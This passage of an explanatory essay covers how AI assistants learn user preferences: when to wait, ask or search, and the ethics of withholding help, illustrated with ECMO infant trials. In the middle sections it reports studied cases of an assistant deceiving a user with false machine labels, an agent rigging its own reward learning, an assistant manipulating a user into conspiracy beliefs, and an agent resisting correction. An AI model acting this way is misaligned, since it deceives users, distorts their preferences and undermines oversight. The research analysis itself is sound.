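Here $t$ is the moment when the assistant learns the goal, $s_i$ is the situation at step $i$, and $\bar R$ is the reward averaged over all the goals the user might have. $\text{POWER}(s)$ is how well the assistant could do from situation $s$ if it knew the goal, averaged over the possible goals. The first term is the expected reward while waiting, and the second is the assistant's ability to serve whichever goal it learns.

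If the goal has the same probability $p$ of arriving at every step, the problem becomes much easier. The assistant can score each situation by

$$R'(s) = (1-p)\,\bar R(s) + p\,\bar V(s),$$

where $\bar V(s)$ is the average over goals of the best total reward from $s$ onwards, and use a discount factor of $(1-p)\gamma$. The hidden goal drops out of the calculation, and what remains is an ordinary planning problem that computers can solve efficiently.

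For example, suppose a kitchen has room for one built-in machine, which makes either dish A or dish B and is permanent once installed. Until the assistant installs one, it can cook only plain meals, worth 5 to the user whatever their taste. With the machine for A, every dinner is worth 10 to a user who prefers A and 0 to a user who prefers B. The assistant assigns a probability of 0.7 to the user preferring A, and the discount factor is 0.9. Each evening, with probability $p$, the user says which dish they prefer, and the assistant can then install the right machine before the next dinner.

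If $p$ is 0.1, a plain meal scores 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 95 = 14. The 95 is tonight's 5 plus the discounted value of getting every later dinner right. The machine for A scores 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 70 = 13.3, so the assistant should cook plain meals and wait. The table lists the expected discounted totals for three plans.

| Chance each evening that the user says | Average wait (evenings) | Install A at once | Plain meals until then | Serve nothing until then |
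|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 50 | 70 | 57.6 | 15.3 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 70 | 65.5 | 31.0 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 70 | 73.7 | 47.4 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 70 | 82.1 | 64.3 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 70 | 90.9 | 81.8 |

Cooking plain meals is better than installing A if the average wait is shorter than about 13 evenings. Serving nothing also keeps both options open, but it is better than installing A only if the average wait is under 4 evenings, and it is never better than cooking plain meals. The earlier result on option value favours waiting before an act that can't be undone, but it gives no reason to be idle in the meantime.

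Turner and colleagues used their criterion to grade an existing method that penalises an agent for changing how well it could pursue a set of randomly chosen goals. In one small grid world, an agent heading for its target can push a crate into a corner and get it permanently stuck. In another, it can bump into a pacing person. The agent received its true goal after 10 of 20 steps. They compared the penalised agent with one that simply went for the target, over 1,000 random true goals. The penalised agent did better in 78% of cases with the crate, but in only 49% with the pacing person.

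The researchers don't know why the two differ. A bump may close off fewer later goals than a stuck crate does. If so, an agent that only keeps its options open would still need to learn that people dislike it when robots knock into them.

Keeping options open also carries a more serious risk. Turner and colleagues warn that an agent that preserves its own abilities may stop people from correcting it or wander so far off that they can't easily reach it. Neither can happen in the delayed specification game, because the assistant can't influence when the goal arrives.

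An assistant can try to keep the user's options open instead of its own. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) has the assistant increase the user's empowerment, which measures how much control the user's actions give them over what happens next. In the paper's example, a person faces four closed doors. One robot tries to infer the person's goal and wrongly concludes that they want door B. Another robot, which increases the person's empowerment, opens B and C. It leaves A shut because the person can't fit through, and D because it leads to the same place as C.

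*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) extends this approach to larger problems, including the cooperative cooking game Overcooked. The approach suits an assistant that knows very little about the person's goal. When the assistant knows more, the approach ignores that information, so C still counts as worth opening when the person is plainly walking towards B.

### What kind of answer can wait?

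Working ahead is safe only if the work doesn't depend on the missing answer. The earlier experiment by Gulati and colleagues gives some idea of how often the work does depend on it. In that experiment, AI models received missing details partway through a task, in messages such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format."

The table shows how many percentage points higher the success rate was when the answer came after a given share of the expected actions than when it never came.

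| Type of task and missing information | After 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short tool jobs: the goal | +38 | +10 | +4 | -1 | -1 |
| Short tool jobs: which data to use | +13 | +3 | +3 | -1 | -8 |
| Code repair: the goal | +40 | +35 | +21 | +35 | +25 |
| Code repair: which data to use | +37 | +29 | +16 | +16 | +12 |
| Code repair: a rule to follow | +25 | +18 | +18 | +18 | +12 |

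Gulati and colleagues conclude that answers about the goal lose their value fastest. In the short tool jobs, these answers did lose the most points, but between the 10% and 30% marks, answers about the goal and answers about the data both lost about three quarters of their initial benefit. In code repair, answers about the goal kept more of their value. Each row covers only 18 to 31 combinations of task and model, so even the larger changes, such as the dip at 50% for code-repair goals, may be chance. The difference between the two types of task is clearer than the difference between the kinds of information.

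The format example shows why the short jobs left little room to recover from a late answer. When they weren't told the format, all three models produced JSON, which is meant for programs, but the user wanted a file for a spreadsheet. If they learned this halfway through, two of them had to throw away three to five actions, in jobs that took no more than twenty. By the 90% mark, all three had already finished the job in the wrong format.

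The researchers also measured the share of actions before the answer that had effects never seen when the model knew everything from the start. In simulated office jobs, this share rose from 0% when the answer came at the 10% mark to 22% at the 90% mark, so the models would have done most of that work anyway. In the short tool jobs, it rose from 38% to 53%. These figures probably overstate the waste, because some of the extra actions taught the models something useful. An assistant that knew which detail was missing could also start with the steps that didn't depend on it.

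In a separate test, models could choose whether and when to ask. Over 100 sessions each on office jobs, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through. Gemini 3 Flash never asked, although the instructions warned that critical information might be missing. Gulati and colleagues describe this timing as too late for questions about the goal. That is hard to establish from these jobs because they were so difficult. On the jobs used to test a missing goal, models completed 20% when given full instructions and 12% when the goal was left out.

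### Several assistants and one busy person

The models could find some of the missing details without asking the user. When a task left out which table held the customer records, they searched the database and eventually found it. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) includes this kind of search in a model of one person overseeing several assistants, such as a manager whose assistants each handle one purchase.

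Each assistant lacks one piece of information, perhaps the latest acceptable delivery date. In each period, the assistant can search old records for this information or do work that doesn't depend on it, such as adding up suppliers' prices. It can also send the user a question and keep searching or working until the user answers. In each period, the user is available with probability $a$ and answers at most one question. If a search succeeds first, the assistant withdraws its question.

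The records may not contain the information. If they do with probability $p$, and each search then finds it with probability $\alpha$, the chance that the next search succeeds after $k$ failures is

$$q(k) = \frac{p\,\alpha\,(1-\alpha)^k}{1-p+p\,(1-\alpha)^k}.$$

Each failed search is evidence that there is nothing to find. The assistant weighs this evidence against four penalties: $w$ for each period in which the task is unfinished, $c$ for each search, $\kappa$ for interrupting the user with a question, and $\eta$ for the user's time answering it.

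For an assistant with no other work left, Wang and colleagues prove that the best policy needs only two thresholds. Before asking, it searches until a certain number of searches have failed, and then sends the question. After asking, it keeps searching while the user is away as long as

$$q(k)\left(\eta + \frac{w}{a}\right) > c,$$

where $1/a$ is the average wait for the user. In one example, a period of delay and an answer each cost 1, and a search costs 0.1. The user is available half the time. The records contain the information with probability 0.6, and if it is there, each search has an even chance of finding it. An assistant that has already asked then gives up searching after five failures. How soon it asks depends on the interruption. It asks at once if $\kappa$ is 1.5 or less, after one failure if $\kappa$ is 3, and after six if $\kappa$ is 60. With such a costly interruption, it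 searches for longer before asking than it would afterwards, because a successful search can still save the 60.

Having other work to do can lead the helper to ask its question earlier. The next table gives the expected total cost for $w = \kappa = \eta = 1$, $c = 0.1$ and $a = 0.5$, assuming an even chance that the records contain the information and that one search is enough to find out whether they do.

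| Work left that doesn't need the answer | Search first | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One period | 3.60 | 3.55 |

An assistant with nothing else to do loses no working time by searching, and half the time the search spares the user a question. If the assistant still has a period of work left, searching delays that work, but it can keep working while it waits for an answer. So it asks straight away, and the chance that the user has to answer rises from 50% to 75%. In the kitchen, an assistant that still has onions to chop should ask now and chop while it waits.

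This result depends on the assistant being able to search after asking and withdraw the question. If asking ended the search, the assistant with work left would search first, at a cost of 3.60. Allowing withdrawal therefore lowers the total cost, even though the user answers more often. Someone who compared the two designs only by how often they bothered the user would choose the one with the higher total cost.

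When several questions are waiting, the user has to answer one of them first. Wang and colleagues prove that no way of scoring each task by its urgency and its search's chance of success will always pick the best question to answer first. Three purchases can illustrate the example they use in their proof.

- The laptops are urgent, with a delay cost of 4 per period, and a search has a 75% chance of finding the missing detail.
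- The chairs have a delay cost of 1 and a search success rate of 10%.
- The posters have a delay cost of 0.5, and only the user knows the answer.

The user is always available, and the only work left is to find the missing details. With only the laptops and chairs, the user should answer the laptop question first, for a total cost of 6.10 instead of 6.14. When the posters are added, the user should answer the chair question first, for a total cost of 7.36 instead of 7.65. If the user answers the laptop question first, both the chairs and the posters will still need an answer nine times in ten. If the user answers the chair question first, the laptop search will probably succeed in the meantime, leaving only the posters. Adding the posters changes nothing about the laptops or the chairs, so a score computed from each task alone can't give the right order in both cases.

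Computing the best plan for many tasks takes too long because the number of possible situations grows exponentially with the number of tasks. Wang and colleagues solve the problem exactly for each task alone and for each pair of tasks, then subtract the two separate delay penalties from the pair's total. This difference is the added penalty from sharing the user. For two tasks that can't proceed without the user, it equals the lower of their delay penalties times the average wait. If the user is available half the time, the average wait is 2 time steps, so delay penalties of 4 and 1 per step give a difference of 2. The policy adds up these differences to estimate the future penalty of each possible plan and picks the plan with the lowest estimate.

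In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, this policy came within 0.07% of the lowest possible cost on average, and within 1.9% in the worst case. Its costs were 18% lower than if the assistants always asked, 29% lower than if each searched once and then asked, and 31% lower than if they asked in random order. Most of that gain came from choosing sensibly between searching and asking for each task, rather than from coordination. A policy that did this but ignored the queue for the user's attention was only 1.2% above the optimum on average. Taking the queue into account matters more when it is long, and reduced costs by 12% with 48 tasks.

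Wang and colleagues also had a language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, carry out groups of four purchasing tasks. The policies decided when to search, work or ask, so this didn't test how well the model would make those choices by itself. When searching was expensive, taking the queue into account saved 11% on average if the user was rarely available and nothing if the user was always available. The saving with a rarely available user varied widely across the ten groups of tasks, but its average was close to the 9% that the theory predicted.

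The model assumes that every answer and every successful search is correct. This held in the purchasing tasks because a script supplied the user's answers and the language model correctly judged every document it found. Real users misremember, and old records go out of date. An assistant that stops searching as soon as it gets an answer will do the wrong job if that answer is wrong. The policy also requires estimates of how often the user is available and how often searches succeed. Moderate errors in these estimates raised the policy's average cost very little, but in the worst case it was 10% above the optimum.

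Real people also tend to answer several questions in a row, while the user in the model answers one per period. The assistant in the model never acts on a guess, so it can't carry on without the answer and fix the result when the answer comes, as the code-repair models did. Wang and colleagues suggest adding this option, which would let an assistant with no safe work left start on its best guess when mistakes are easy to undo.

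## Can the search for preferences distort them or mislead the person?

An assistant can learn what a user wants by asking, by searching records, or by arranging a situation, real or invented, in which the user's behaviour will reveal it. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) showed that an assistant can have a reason to give the user a false picture even if it wants exactly what the user wants. In the games studied, the user and the assistant may each see only part of the situation, and the assistant can affect what the user sees. An action counts as observation interference if another action would have had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but given the user more information.

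### A false choice between two machines

In one of their examples, a user must choose between two machines on a computer cluster to run a job. Some machines are built around graphics processors (GPUs) and others around ordinary processors (CPUs) made by either AMD or Intel. The user cares a lot about GPU versus CPU and a little about the brand. The assistant knows neither preference, and later it must choose a machine for another job on the user's behalf.

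Sometimes both machines on offer are CPU machines, one from each brand. A user who sees this picks their favourite brand, so the assistant learns nothing about whether they prefer GPUs or CPUs. But the assistant can change the display so that one machine appears to have GPUs. The user's pick then reveals which type they prefer, although they get a CPU machine either way.

The right machine is worth 1 on the first job and 10 on the second. The table gives the average results when both machines are CPU machines, assuming all preferences are equally likely and the false label is unrelated to the brand.

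| What happens | First job | Second job | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant shows the true labels | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| The assistant labels one machine as a GPU machine | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| The assistant shows the true labels and the user says which type they prefer | 1 | 10 | 11 |

The incentive to mislead depends on the user acting naively, which here means picking whatever is best for the current job. A more calculating user could look at the true labels and pick the first machine to mean "I prefer GPUs" and the second to mean "I prefer CPUs". This also earns 10.5, but the user and the assistant would have to agree on the code beforehand, and the user would have to ignore the brand they like. Emmons and colleagues consider this implausible. They prove that in some games, every best pair of policies has either a user who doesn't act naively or an assistant that interferes.

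Letting the assistant send messages doesn't change this, because the user has the missing information. If messages can go both ways, there is always a best pair of policies in which the user acts naively and the assistant doesn't interfere. This result assumes that communication takes no time or effort. Emmons and colleagues caution that in practice it takes the user both, and that the user and assistant may misunderstand each other. In the example, telling the assistant is better than the false label only if doing so lowers the total by less than 0.5.

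That margin overstates the value of the false label. Emmons and colleagues have in mind an assistant with so many decisions to make that asking every time would be cumbersome. But if the user's preference stays the same from job to job, the assistant needs to ask only once. The totals also omit the trust lost if the user discovers that the label was false. If that trust is worth more than 4.5, true labels are better even when the user can't say anything.

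Emmons and colleagues speak of interference rather than deception because a user who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate beliefs. Such a user would know that a GPU label is sometimes false and still do best to pick by the label. A user who doesn't know the policy is misled. If the assistant admits that this particular label is false, the user goes back to picking by brand. But the assistant could then learn the same thing without lying by asking, "If one of these had GPUs, would you take it?"

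### Why more information seems to hurt

The cluster example is consistent with the theorem that free information never hurts a single decision-maker. The true labels are worth 0.5 to the user on the first job, as the theorem predicts. The gain of 5 comes from the second job, where the assistant decides using what it learned from the user's pick on the first. With the true labels, the assistant learns nothing useful from that pick.

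Emmons and colleagues extend the theorem to two players who share a goal and both play as well as possible. There is always a best pair of policies in which the assistant could not give the user more information by switching to an equivalent policy, since the user could ignore anything extra.

This holds for whole policies but not for single actions. In another example, a user wants to install one of ten versions of a program. The assistant knows which versions work with the user's other software, but it can only hide versions from the list, so the best it can do is hide every version that won't work. Each deletion conceals that a version is available, but a user who knows the rule can infer that the remaining versions work. In the cluster example, by contrast, the false label reduces the user's information under both definitions.

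An assistant can also have a reason to hide details because people make mistakes. Suppose a user has to choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. A full manual gives the exact values, while a short summary says only which setting is better, so the user expects it to be worth 4. A noisily rational user with $\beta = 1$ gets an average value of 3.93 with the summary and 3.86 with the manual. This user picks the worse setting 27% of the time when they expect a difference of 1, but only 2% when they expect a difference of 4. Emmons and colleagues attribute the result to a long manual being easier to misread, but their calculation doesn't include length. The advantage is small and comes entirely from assuming that people choose more carelessly when less is at stake.

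### Making things fail to see the reaction

Asking works in the cluster example because the user knows the answer. It may not work if users misjudge their own experience. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that an observer who sees only choices can't detect some distortions, however long it watches. Suppose a user enjoys curry on 80% of evenings but doesn't notice the enjoyment on a quarter of those evenings. Their choices will look exactly like those of someone who enjoys curry on 60% of evenings and always notices.

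Biechy and colleagues also studied confirmation bias, in which people discount disappointments with something they already believe is good. Their test makes the favoured option fail repeatedly. An unbiased user soon gives up on it, while a biased one keeps choosing it. In simulations, an observer that also dictated the user's choices needed 16 rounds to distinguish biased from unbiased users with about 95% accuracy. An observer that waited for users to pick the option themselves needed 27 rounds, but put unbiased users through an average of 9.6 forced failures instead of 16.1.

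At one dinner a day, even the gentler test would mean deliberately spoiling meals for well over a week. Biechy and colleagues call 16 forced failures in a row far too disruptive for real use and want a strict ban on fabricating outcomes. The assistant would also learn nothing from the test about the user who misses a quarter of the good curries, because forced failures don't distinguish that user from the similar one.

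A robot can also act in ways that provoke a person into revealing their goal. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) tests this in hide and seek, where the seeker knows the hider's possible routes but not which one they have chosen. In the test with a human player, one of the researchers controlled the hider, so the result provides little evidence of how other people would react.

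### When the learner can choose the answer

The assistant in the cluster example misleads the user but learns the truth. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) describes learners that distort what they learn. In its example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. Becoming a banker is easier and gives a reward of 10, while becoming a doctor gives 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can set the goal by choosing which parent to ask.

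Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's policy affects which goal it should expect to learn. The process is unriggable if

$$\sum_h P(h \mid \pi)\,\mathbb{E}[R \mid h]$$

is the same for every policy $\pi$, where $h$ is a complete history of actions and observations and $\mathbb{E}[R \mid h]$ is the average reward function that the process assigns after that history. Ordinary Bayesian learning about a fixed preference has this property, because the average of the possible later beliefs equals the current belief. An assistant that updates this way, with a correct model of the user, can't plan to be persuaded of something convenient. The child can, because the rule treats whichever answer comes first as the truth.

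An unriggable process can still go wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program is supposed to be rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the two goals without swapping the sides. Each goal still has a probability of one half, so the average is unchanged, but the program is now rewarded for losing, which is much easier. Armstrong and colleagues therefore define a stricter condition, calling a process uninfluenceable if the goal depends only on facts about the world that the agent's actions can't change. The child's process would meet this condition if the parents always agreed, because either answer would then reveal the same fact.

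In one experiment, simple agents were trained on a grid with a mother, a father, some money and a stethoscope. Each step reduced the reward by 0.1. One agent was in a world where the mother always said "banker". It walked to her before collecting the money and earned 9.5, although going straight to the money would have earned 9.9. The agent could already predict her answer, but it asked anyway because only her spoken answer could make banking its goal.

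Another agent, in a world where both parents would say "doctor", avoided them and took the money. Until it asked, its rule gave each career a weight of one half, so the money scored 4.9. Under the goal either parent would have given it, the agent earned -0.1. It avoided an answer because the answer would have changed its goal to a less rewarding one. The theorem about free information doesn't cover answers that change the decision-maker's own goal.

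An assistant choosing dinner could do the same. If its score depends on satisfying whatever preference the user states, and it is good at pasta, it has a reason to ask, "Shall I make your favourite pasta?" Armstrong and colleagues propose that the agent instead aim for the goal that the process would have produced if the agent had followed a fixed default policy. In the grid, the default was to go to the mother. The agent could predict her answer in both worlds, so it went straight to the money in one and to the stethoscope in the other.

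This remedy has serious drawbacks. The designer has to choose the default and define in advance what counts as asking and whom to ask. In the grid, the choice of default made the mother right by definition, even when the father disagreed. Armstrong and colleagues say that a process people can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable. Ordinary corrections, such as "not fish tonight", can simply be evidence. But a user who says "ignore what I order when I'm tired" changes what counts as evidence, and an assistant that can influence whether they say this can steer the result.

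### Discovered or produced?

All of this assumes there is a correct preference to find. Even Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, whose user wants something different each round, fix the whole sequence of preferences before play begins, so the assistant cannot influence them. In real life, trying to learn a preference may change it. Suppose a user values both dishes at 5, and a month of eating either one raises its value to 8. An assistant that serves A for a month and then asks will hear that the user prefers A. If it serves B instead, it will hear the opposite. Either way, its belief about the user is accurate, but its experiment created the preference.

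Psychologists have found many ways that the search for preferences can distort them, which Kanwal and Tran (2026) review in *Constructive Alignment*. People judge a medical treatment more favourably when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear the equivalent number who die. Their preferences can also depend on whether they have to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. After choosing, people often come to value the chosen option more and the rejected one less. This happens most when their initial preferences are weak or uncertain, which is also when an assistant has most reason to experiment. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) adds that a user's next prompt may partly reflect the assistant's earlier replies, so repeated choices aren't necessarily evidence of a fixed preference.

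In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model the user's preferences as part of the situation, so the assistant's actions can change them. They define a policy as influencing the user if it changes the probabilities of the ways those preferences could develop, compared with the assistant doing nothing.

By this definition, an assistant influences a user if it gets them to try a curry they would never have ordered and they like it. Most people would say that the user discovered a taste for curry. In the bandit model of Chan and colleagues, the user can only have discovered it, because tastes are fixed from the start. Influence in this sense therefore doesn't show that the assistant produced the preference.

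A better test is whether the preference depends on how the user arrived at it. If they would end up preferring curry whichever dish they tried first and however the assistant described it, they probably discovered something about themselves. If a different order or description would have led to a different favourite, the assistant at least partly produced the preference. This test is similar to asking whether the learning process is riggable, but it applies to the user's own preferences instead of the assistant's beliefs.

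Existing experiments rarely check whether the search for preferences distorts them or misleads the person. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) argue that assistants should help people form preferences by showing them examples and explaining unfamiliar features. They asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater. Participants who were unsure could request examples or an explanation, and all of them did so for at least one feature. They then stated a preference in 85% of cases after examples and in 75% after explanations. But any written preference counted as a success, so these figures don't show whether other examples would have led to other answers. The paper's simulated shoppers have a target item from the start and never change their minds, so an assistant can only discover their preferences, and these tests can't detect distortion either.

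Avoiding all influence would also have drawbacks. In tests with these simulated shoppers, the model Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94% of the time when given the full list of preferences. When it had to draw the preferences out in conversation, the shopper ended up with the right item only 28% of the time, partly because the model hadn't taught the shopper enough to recognise it.

### What the remedies give up

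Carroll and colleagues use the example of Bob, whose assistant can show him conspiracy theories. He hates the first exposure, which is worth -100 to him, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later exposure is worth 100. If the assistant maximises Bob's satisfaction as he feels it at each moment, influencing him becomes worthwhile from the third step. A long horizon therefore increases the reward for influencing a person as well as for learning what they want.

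Giving an assistant a short planning horizon does not reliably prevent these problems. An assistant that looks only one step ahead will serve clickbait, which users enjoy at first but which makes them trust later recommendations less. A longer horizon lets the assistant take that loss of trust into account.

Another approach is to change whose judgment counts. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find a fault in each.

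| Which preferences judge the assistant's actions | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| The person's preferences at each moment | Rewards converting Bob if the horizon is long enough |
| Their preferences at the end | Rewards converting Bob even with a single step |
| Their preferences at the start | Can stop people from changing, or push them towards a life they will hate |
| The preferences they would have had without the assistant | Gives up on helping people improve on those preferences, and can still cause unwanted influence |
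| Their preferences at each moment, with all influence ruled out | Often leaves little to do except nothing |
| Their preferences at the next step only | Allows clickbait and makes the assistant less capable |
| One set of preferences that the designer considers correct | Someone has to decide which set is correct |
| Every set they might come to have, each of which must find the assistant at least as good as inaction | Often permits only inaction |

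In Bob's case, the last rule, which sounds safest, allows only inaction, because his original self objects to any exposure. These very simple examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would. They also show that better knowledge of the user wouldn't solve the problem, since the assistant in them already knows exactly how Bob's preferences work. The mathematics alone can't determine whether the influence is desirable either. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same mathematics can describe a story in which the influence looks desirable, such as one where Bob hates running until he takes it up.

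Kanwal and Tran accept that assistants will influence people and propose limits on how they do it. One limit is a budget for the total change in preferences:

$$\sum_t d\left(\mathbb{E}_\pi[\theta_t],\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\right) \le B,$$

where $\theta_t$ stands for the person's preferences at time $t$, $\pi$ is the assistant's policy, $\pi_0$ is a baseline policy, $d$ measures the distance between the two expected sets of preferences, and $B$ is the budget. A second limit caps the change at each step. The budget would prevent a complete conversion, but it would also restrict a good teacher. Much depends on the baseline, which could be an assistant that does very little or, in education, a human tutor. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is a poor guide when someone is already on a harmful path, such as addiction.

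They also propose that the person should endorse the outcome in retrospect. On its own, this condition would permit what Bob's assistant did, because the converted Bob approves. A further condition, that the assistant must not make the person's factual beliefs less accurate, would rule it out. That condition doesn't help with matters of taste, where there may be no factual error to find.

All these limits require measuring an assistant's influence, which users' opinions of the assistant may not reveal. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) reports a user study in which an AI that personalised its advice using context about the participants changed their decisions, but the study detected no corresponding change in how they rated the AI. Comparing people whose assistants behave differently is more reliable, but it can mean giving some of them less help.

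## When is it wrong to withhold help in order to learn?

Giving some people less help can be unfair to them even when it produces a net gain by the calculation used in the dinner example. That calculation doesn't track who gains and who loses, which is fine as long as all the gains and losses fall on one user.

The person who goes without help often benefits later. The user who cooks alone on the first evening gets better dinners from the second evening on, and people accept such exchanges all the time, for instance when they spend an hour showing a new flatmate where everything is. But if the gain comes much later, the user may not be there to enjoy it. In the earlier case with a 10% chance of the user moving out after each dinner, 27% of users will have left before the fourth dinner, which is when holding back starts to outperform blind guessing.

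Sometimes the benefit of withholding help goes to other people. A developer might have its assistant hold back with a few hundred users to learn how people cook, then use the results to serve everyone who signs up later. The early users each lose an evening of help and get nothing in return. The developer may even be the only one to gain, for example if it wants to know how much help it can remove before people cancel. Losing 7 now to gain 20 later is worthwhile for one person, but if somebody else gets the 20, the loss is a donation, and people normally decide for themselves whether to donate.

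A maths tutor who lets a pupil struggle with an equation is also withholding help, but does so because the pupil learns by struggling. The test that separates this from withholding help in order to learn is whether the helper would still wait if it already knew everything it hoped to find out. The tutor would still wait, but the assistant would start cooking. In practice the purposes can mix, since a tutor who waits also sees where the pupil goes wrong. But an assistant that leaves the user without dinner for an evening can't justify this as a cooking lesson unless the user wanted one.

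### Equipoise in clinical trials

Medicine has the longest experience with this problem. A randomised trial assigns patients to treatments by chance, so some get the one that turns out to be worse, and many of the people who benefit from the result fall ill only later. In 1933 William Thompson proposed giving more patients the treatment that looked better as results came in, so that fewer would get the worse one while doctors were still making sure which was which. His proposal was the origin of Thompson sampling, and it seems to have been the first adaptive trial design proposed, according to *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* (Robertson, Lee and colleagues, 2023).

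Thompson's method still gives some patients the treatment that looks worse, which doctors need to justify. The usual justification is equipoise, or honest uncertainty about which treatment is better. *Rehabilitating equipoise* (2003) describes two views about whose uncertainty counts. Charles Fried required the doctor offering a patient a place in the trial to be personally uncertain, while Benjamin Freedman required uncertainty in the expert community as a whole.

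*Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research* (Freedman, 1987) argues that a doctor's personal uncertainty is too fragile to support a trial. Doctors usually test a new drug because it looks promising, so they may prefer it before the first patient enrols. If they don't, the first pair of results can give them a preference, since it counts for as much in the final statistics as the last pair. Freedman thought that having an independent committee keep the results from the doctors was no better than failing to ring the laboratory for a patient's test results, because doctors have a duty to find out what bears on treatment.

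His alternative, clinical equipoise, requires that expert clinicians disagree about which treatment is better, or be about to, and that the trial have a reasonable prospect of settling the disagreement. A doctor who prefers treatment B can still enrol patients, provided she accepts that competent colleagues prefer A. If her preference is strong and rests on more than a hunch, she may have to tell the patients about it. The trial should stop once no open-minded clinician who saw the results would still favour A.

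These conditions also rule out some trials. If no expert believes in a quack remedy, there is no disagreement for a trial to settle. And if a trial is so artificial that no doctor would change their practice because of it, it exposes patients to risk for nothing.

### The ECMO trials

In the 1980s, doctors had to apply these ideas to newborns who were close to death. Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation, or ECMO, pumps a baby's blood through a machine that adds oxygen, which gives the lungs a few days to recover. A team at the University of Michigan had tried it on 55 dying infants, and 56% survived. The team wanted a randomised trial but was reluctant to withhold a lifesaving treatment from half the infants.

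Bartlett, Roloff and colleagues (1985), in *Extracorporeal Circulation in Neonatal Respiratory Failure*, describe their solution, the "randomized play-the-winner" rule. It works like drawing from an urn that starts with one ball for ECMO and one for conventional care. For each infant, the researchers draw a ball, assign that treatment and put the ball back. They then add a ball for the same treatment if the infant survives, or for the other treatment if the infant dies. Once they have added ten balls of one kind, they stop randomising and give every later infant the treatment that did better.

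The first infant got ECMO and survived. The second had a one-in-three chance of being assigned conventional care, got it, and died. The next eight got ECMO and survived, which ended the randomisation. Two more then got ECMO and survived. Survival meant leaving hospital alive, and three of the eleven survivors died later.

So the comparison rested on one infant, and commentators pointed out that he had been the most severely ill. Such a lopsided result was fairly likely under this rule. If ECMO saved every infant and conventional care saved none, an average of 2 infants in 10 would get conventional care, and in 36% of such trials at most one would. Bartlett and colleagues later thought they should have started with two or three balls of each kind. Starting with three would have raised the average to 3.1 and cut the chance of having at most one infant in conventional care to 13%.

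*Investigating Therapies of Potentially Great Benefit* (Ware, 1989) describes a trial that two Harvard hospitals ran next. In 1982 and 1983, 11 of 13 infants there with severe high blood pressure in the lungs had died under conventional care. The doctors randomly split new patients evenly between the two treatments until four patients in either group had died, then gave every later patient the other treatment. Ware preferred this to a gradual shift because it avoided a long period in which an occasional infant would get the treatment that already looked worse. The table includes a larger British trial that followed.

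| Trial | Conventional care: infants | Deaths | ECMO: infants | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, including the two infants treated after randomisation | 1 | 1 | 11 | 0 |
| Harvard, randomised phase | 10 | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| Harvard, second phase | 0 | – | 20 | 1 |
| United Kingdom, 1993–1995 | 92 | 54 | 93 | 30 |

Ware used a calculation to defend the decision to stop randomising after 19 infants. If ECMO is at first equally likely to be better, worse or no different, the 19 results leave only a 1% chance that it is worse. Ware found it hard to justify assigning more infants by chance after that. Royall (1989), in *Comment*, applied the same calculation to the ten infants whom Michigan had randomised. Those results, available before Harvard had enrolled anyone, also left a 1% chance that ECMO was worse. Royall argued that, by Ware's standard, the Harvard doctors shouldn't have randomised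 any babies.

In *Rejoinder*, Ware (1989) answered that treatment for hundreds or thousands of future infants shouldn't rest on so little evidence, especially when doctors feared ECMO would cause brain haemorrhages. Other people thought the trial had stopped too early. During its second phase, the team asked two neonatal experts and two statisticians for advice. They recommended that the team start randomising again, but it refused.

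Royall also argued that if results from Michigan might not apply at Harvard, then Harvard's results might not apply at Johns Hopkins, and every hospital would need its own trial. This argument is strong when applied to babies' lungs but weaker when applied to tastes. Tastes differ from person to person, so an assistant often has to learn about each user separately.

Clinical equipoise existed at Harvard, although few of the doctors may have been personally uncertain. According to lecture slides by the physician Robert Truog, published by the NIH, neonatologists who opposed ECMO gave infants conventional care on the seventh floor, while surgeons and anaesthetists who favoured ECMO provided it on the fifth. *The Parachute Problem* reports that Truog considers it indefensible to deny newborns in a control group a treatment that might save their lives. Worrall (2008) argues in *Evidence and Ethics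 in Medicine* that ethical questions like this one can't be separated from what counts as good evidence. Further randomisation was wrong if Michigan's results and the earlier records were already enough evidence for ECMO, but statisticians disagree about whether they were.

The British trial partly supports both sides. *UK collaborative randomised trial of neonatal extracorporeal membrane oxygenation* (1996) reports that the trial stopped early because ECMO was clearly better, so the early enthusiasts were right that it helped. But the effect was much smaller than Michigan's results suggested, with one extra survivor for every three or four infants assigned to ECMO. The British infants had a wider range of illnesses, which may explain part of the difference. Historical records had also exaggerated the danger of conventional care at Harvard, where 4 of the 10 infants who received it in the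 trial died, rather than the 8 or so that doctors expected.

It was also the trial with by far the most deaths. If the infants in the conventional group had died at the same rate as those in the ECMO group, about 30 of them would have died instead of 54. Michigan's rule protected the infants in its own trial well, but the result didn't convince doctors, and more infants died while researchers gathered the missing evidence. A design that protects its own participants may do little good overall if someone has to repeat the experiment.

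### Is an assistant ever in equipoise?

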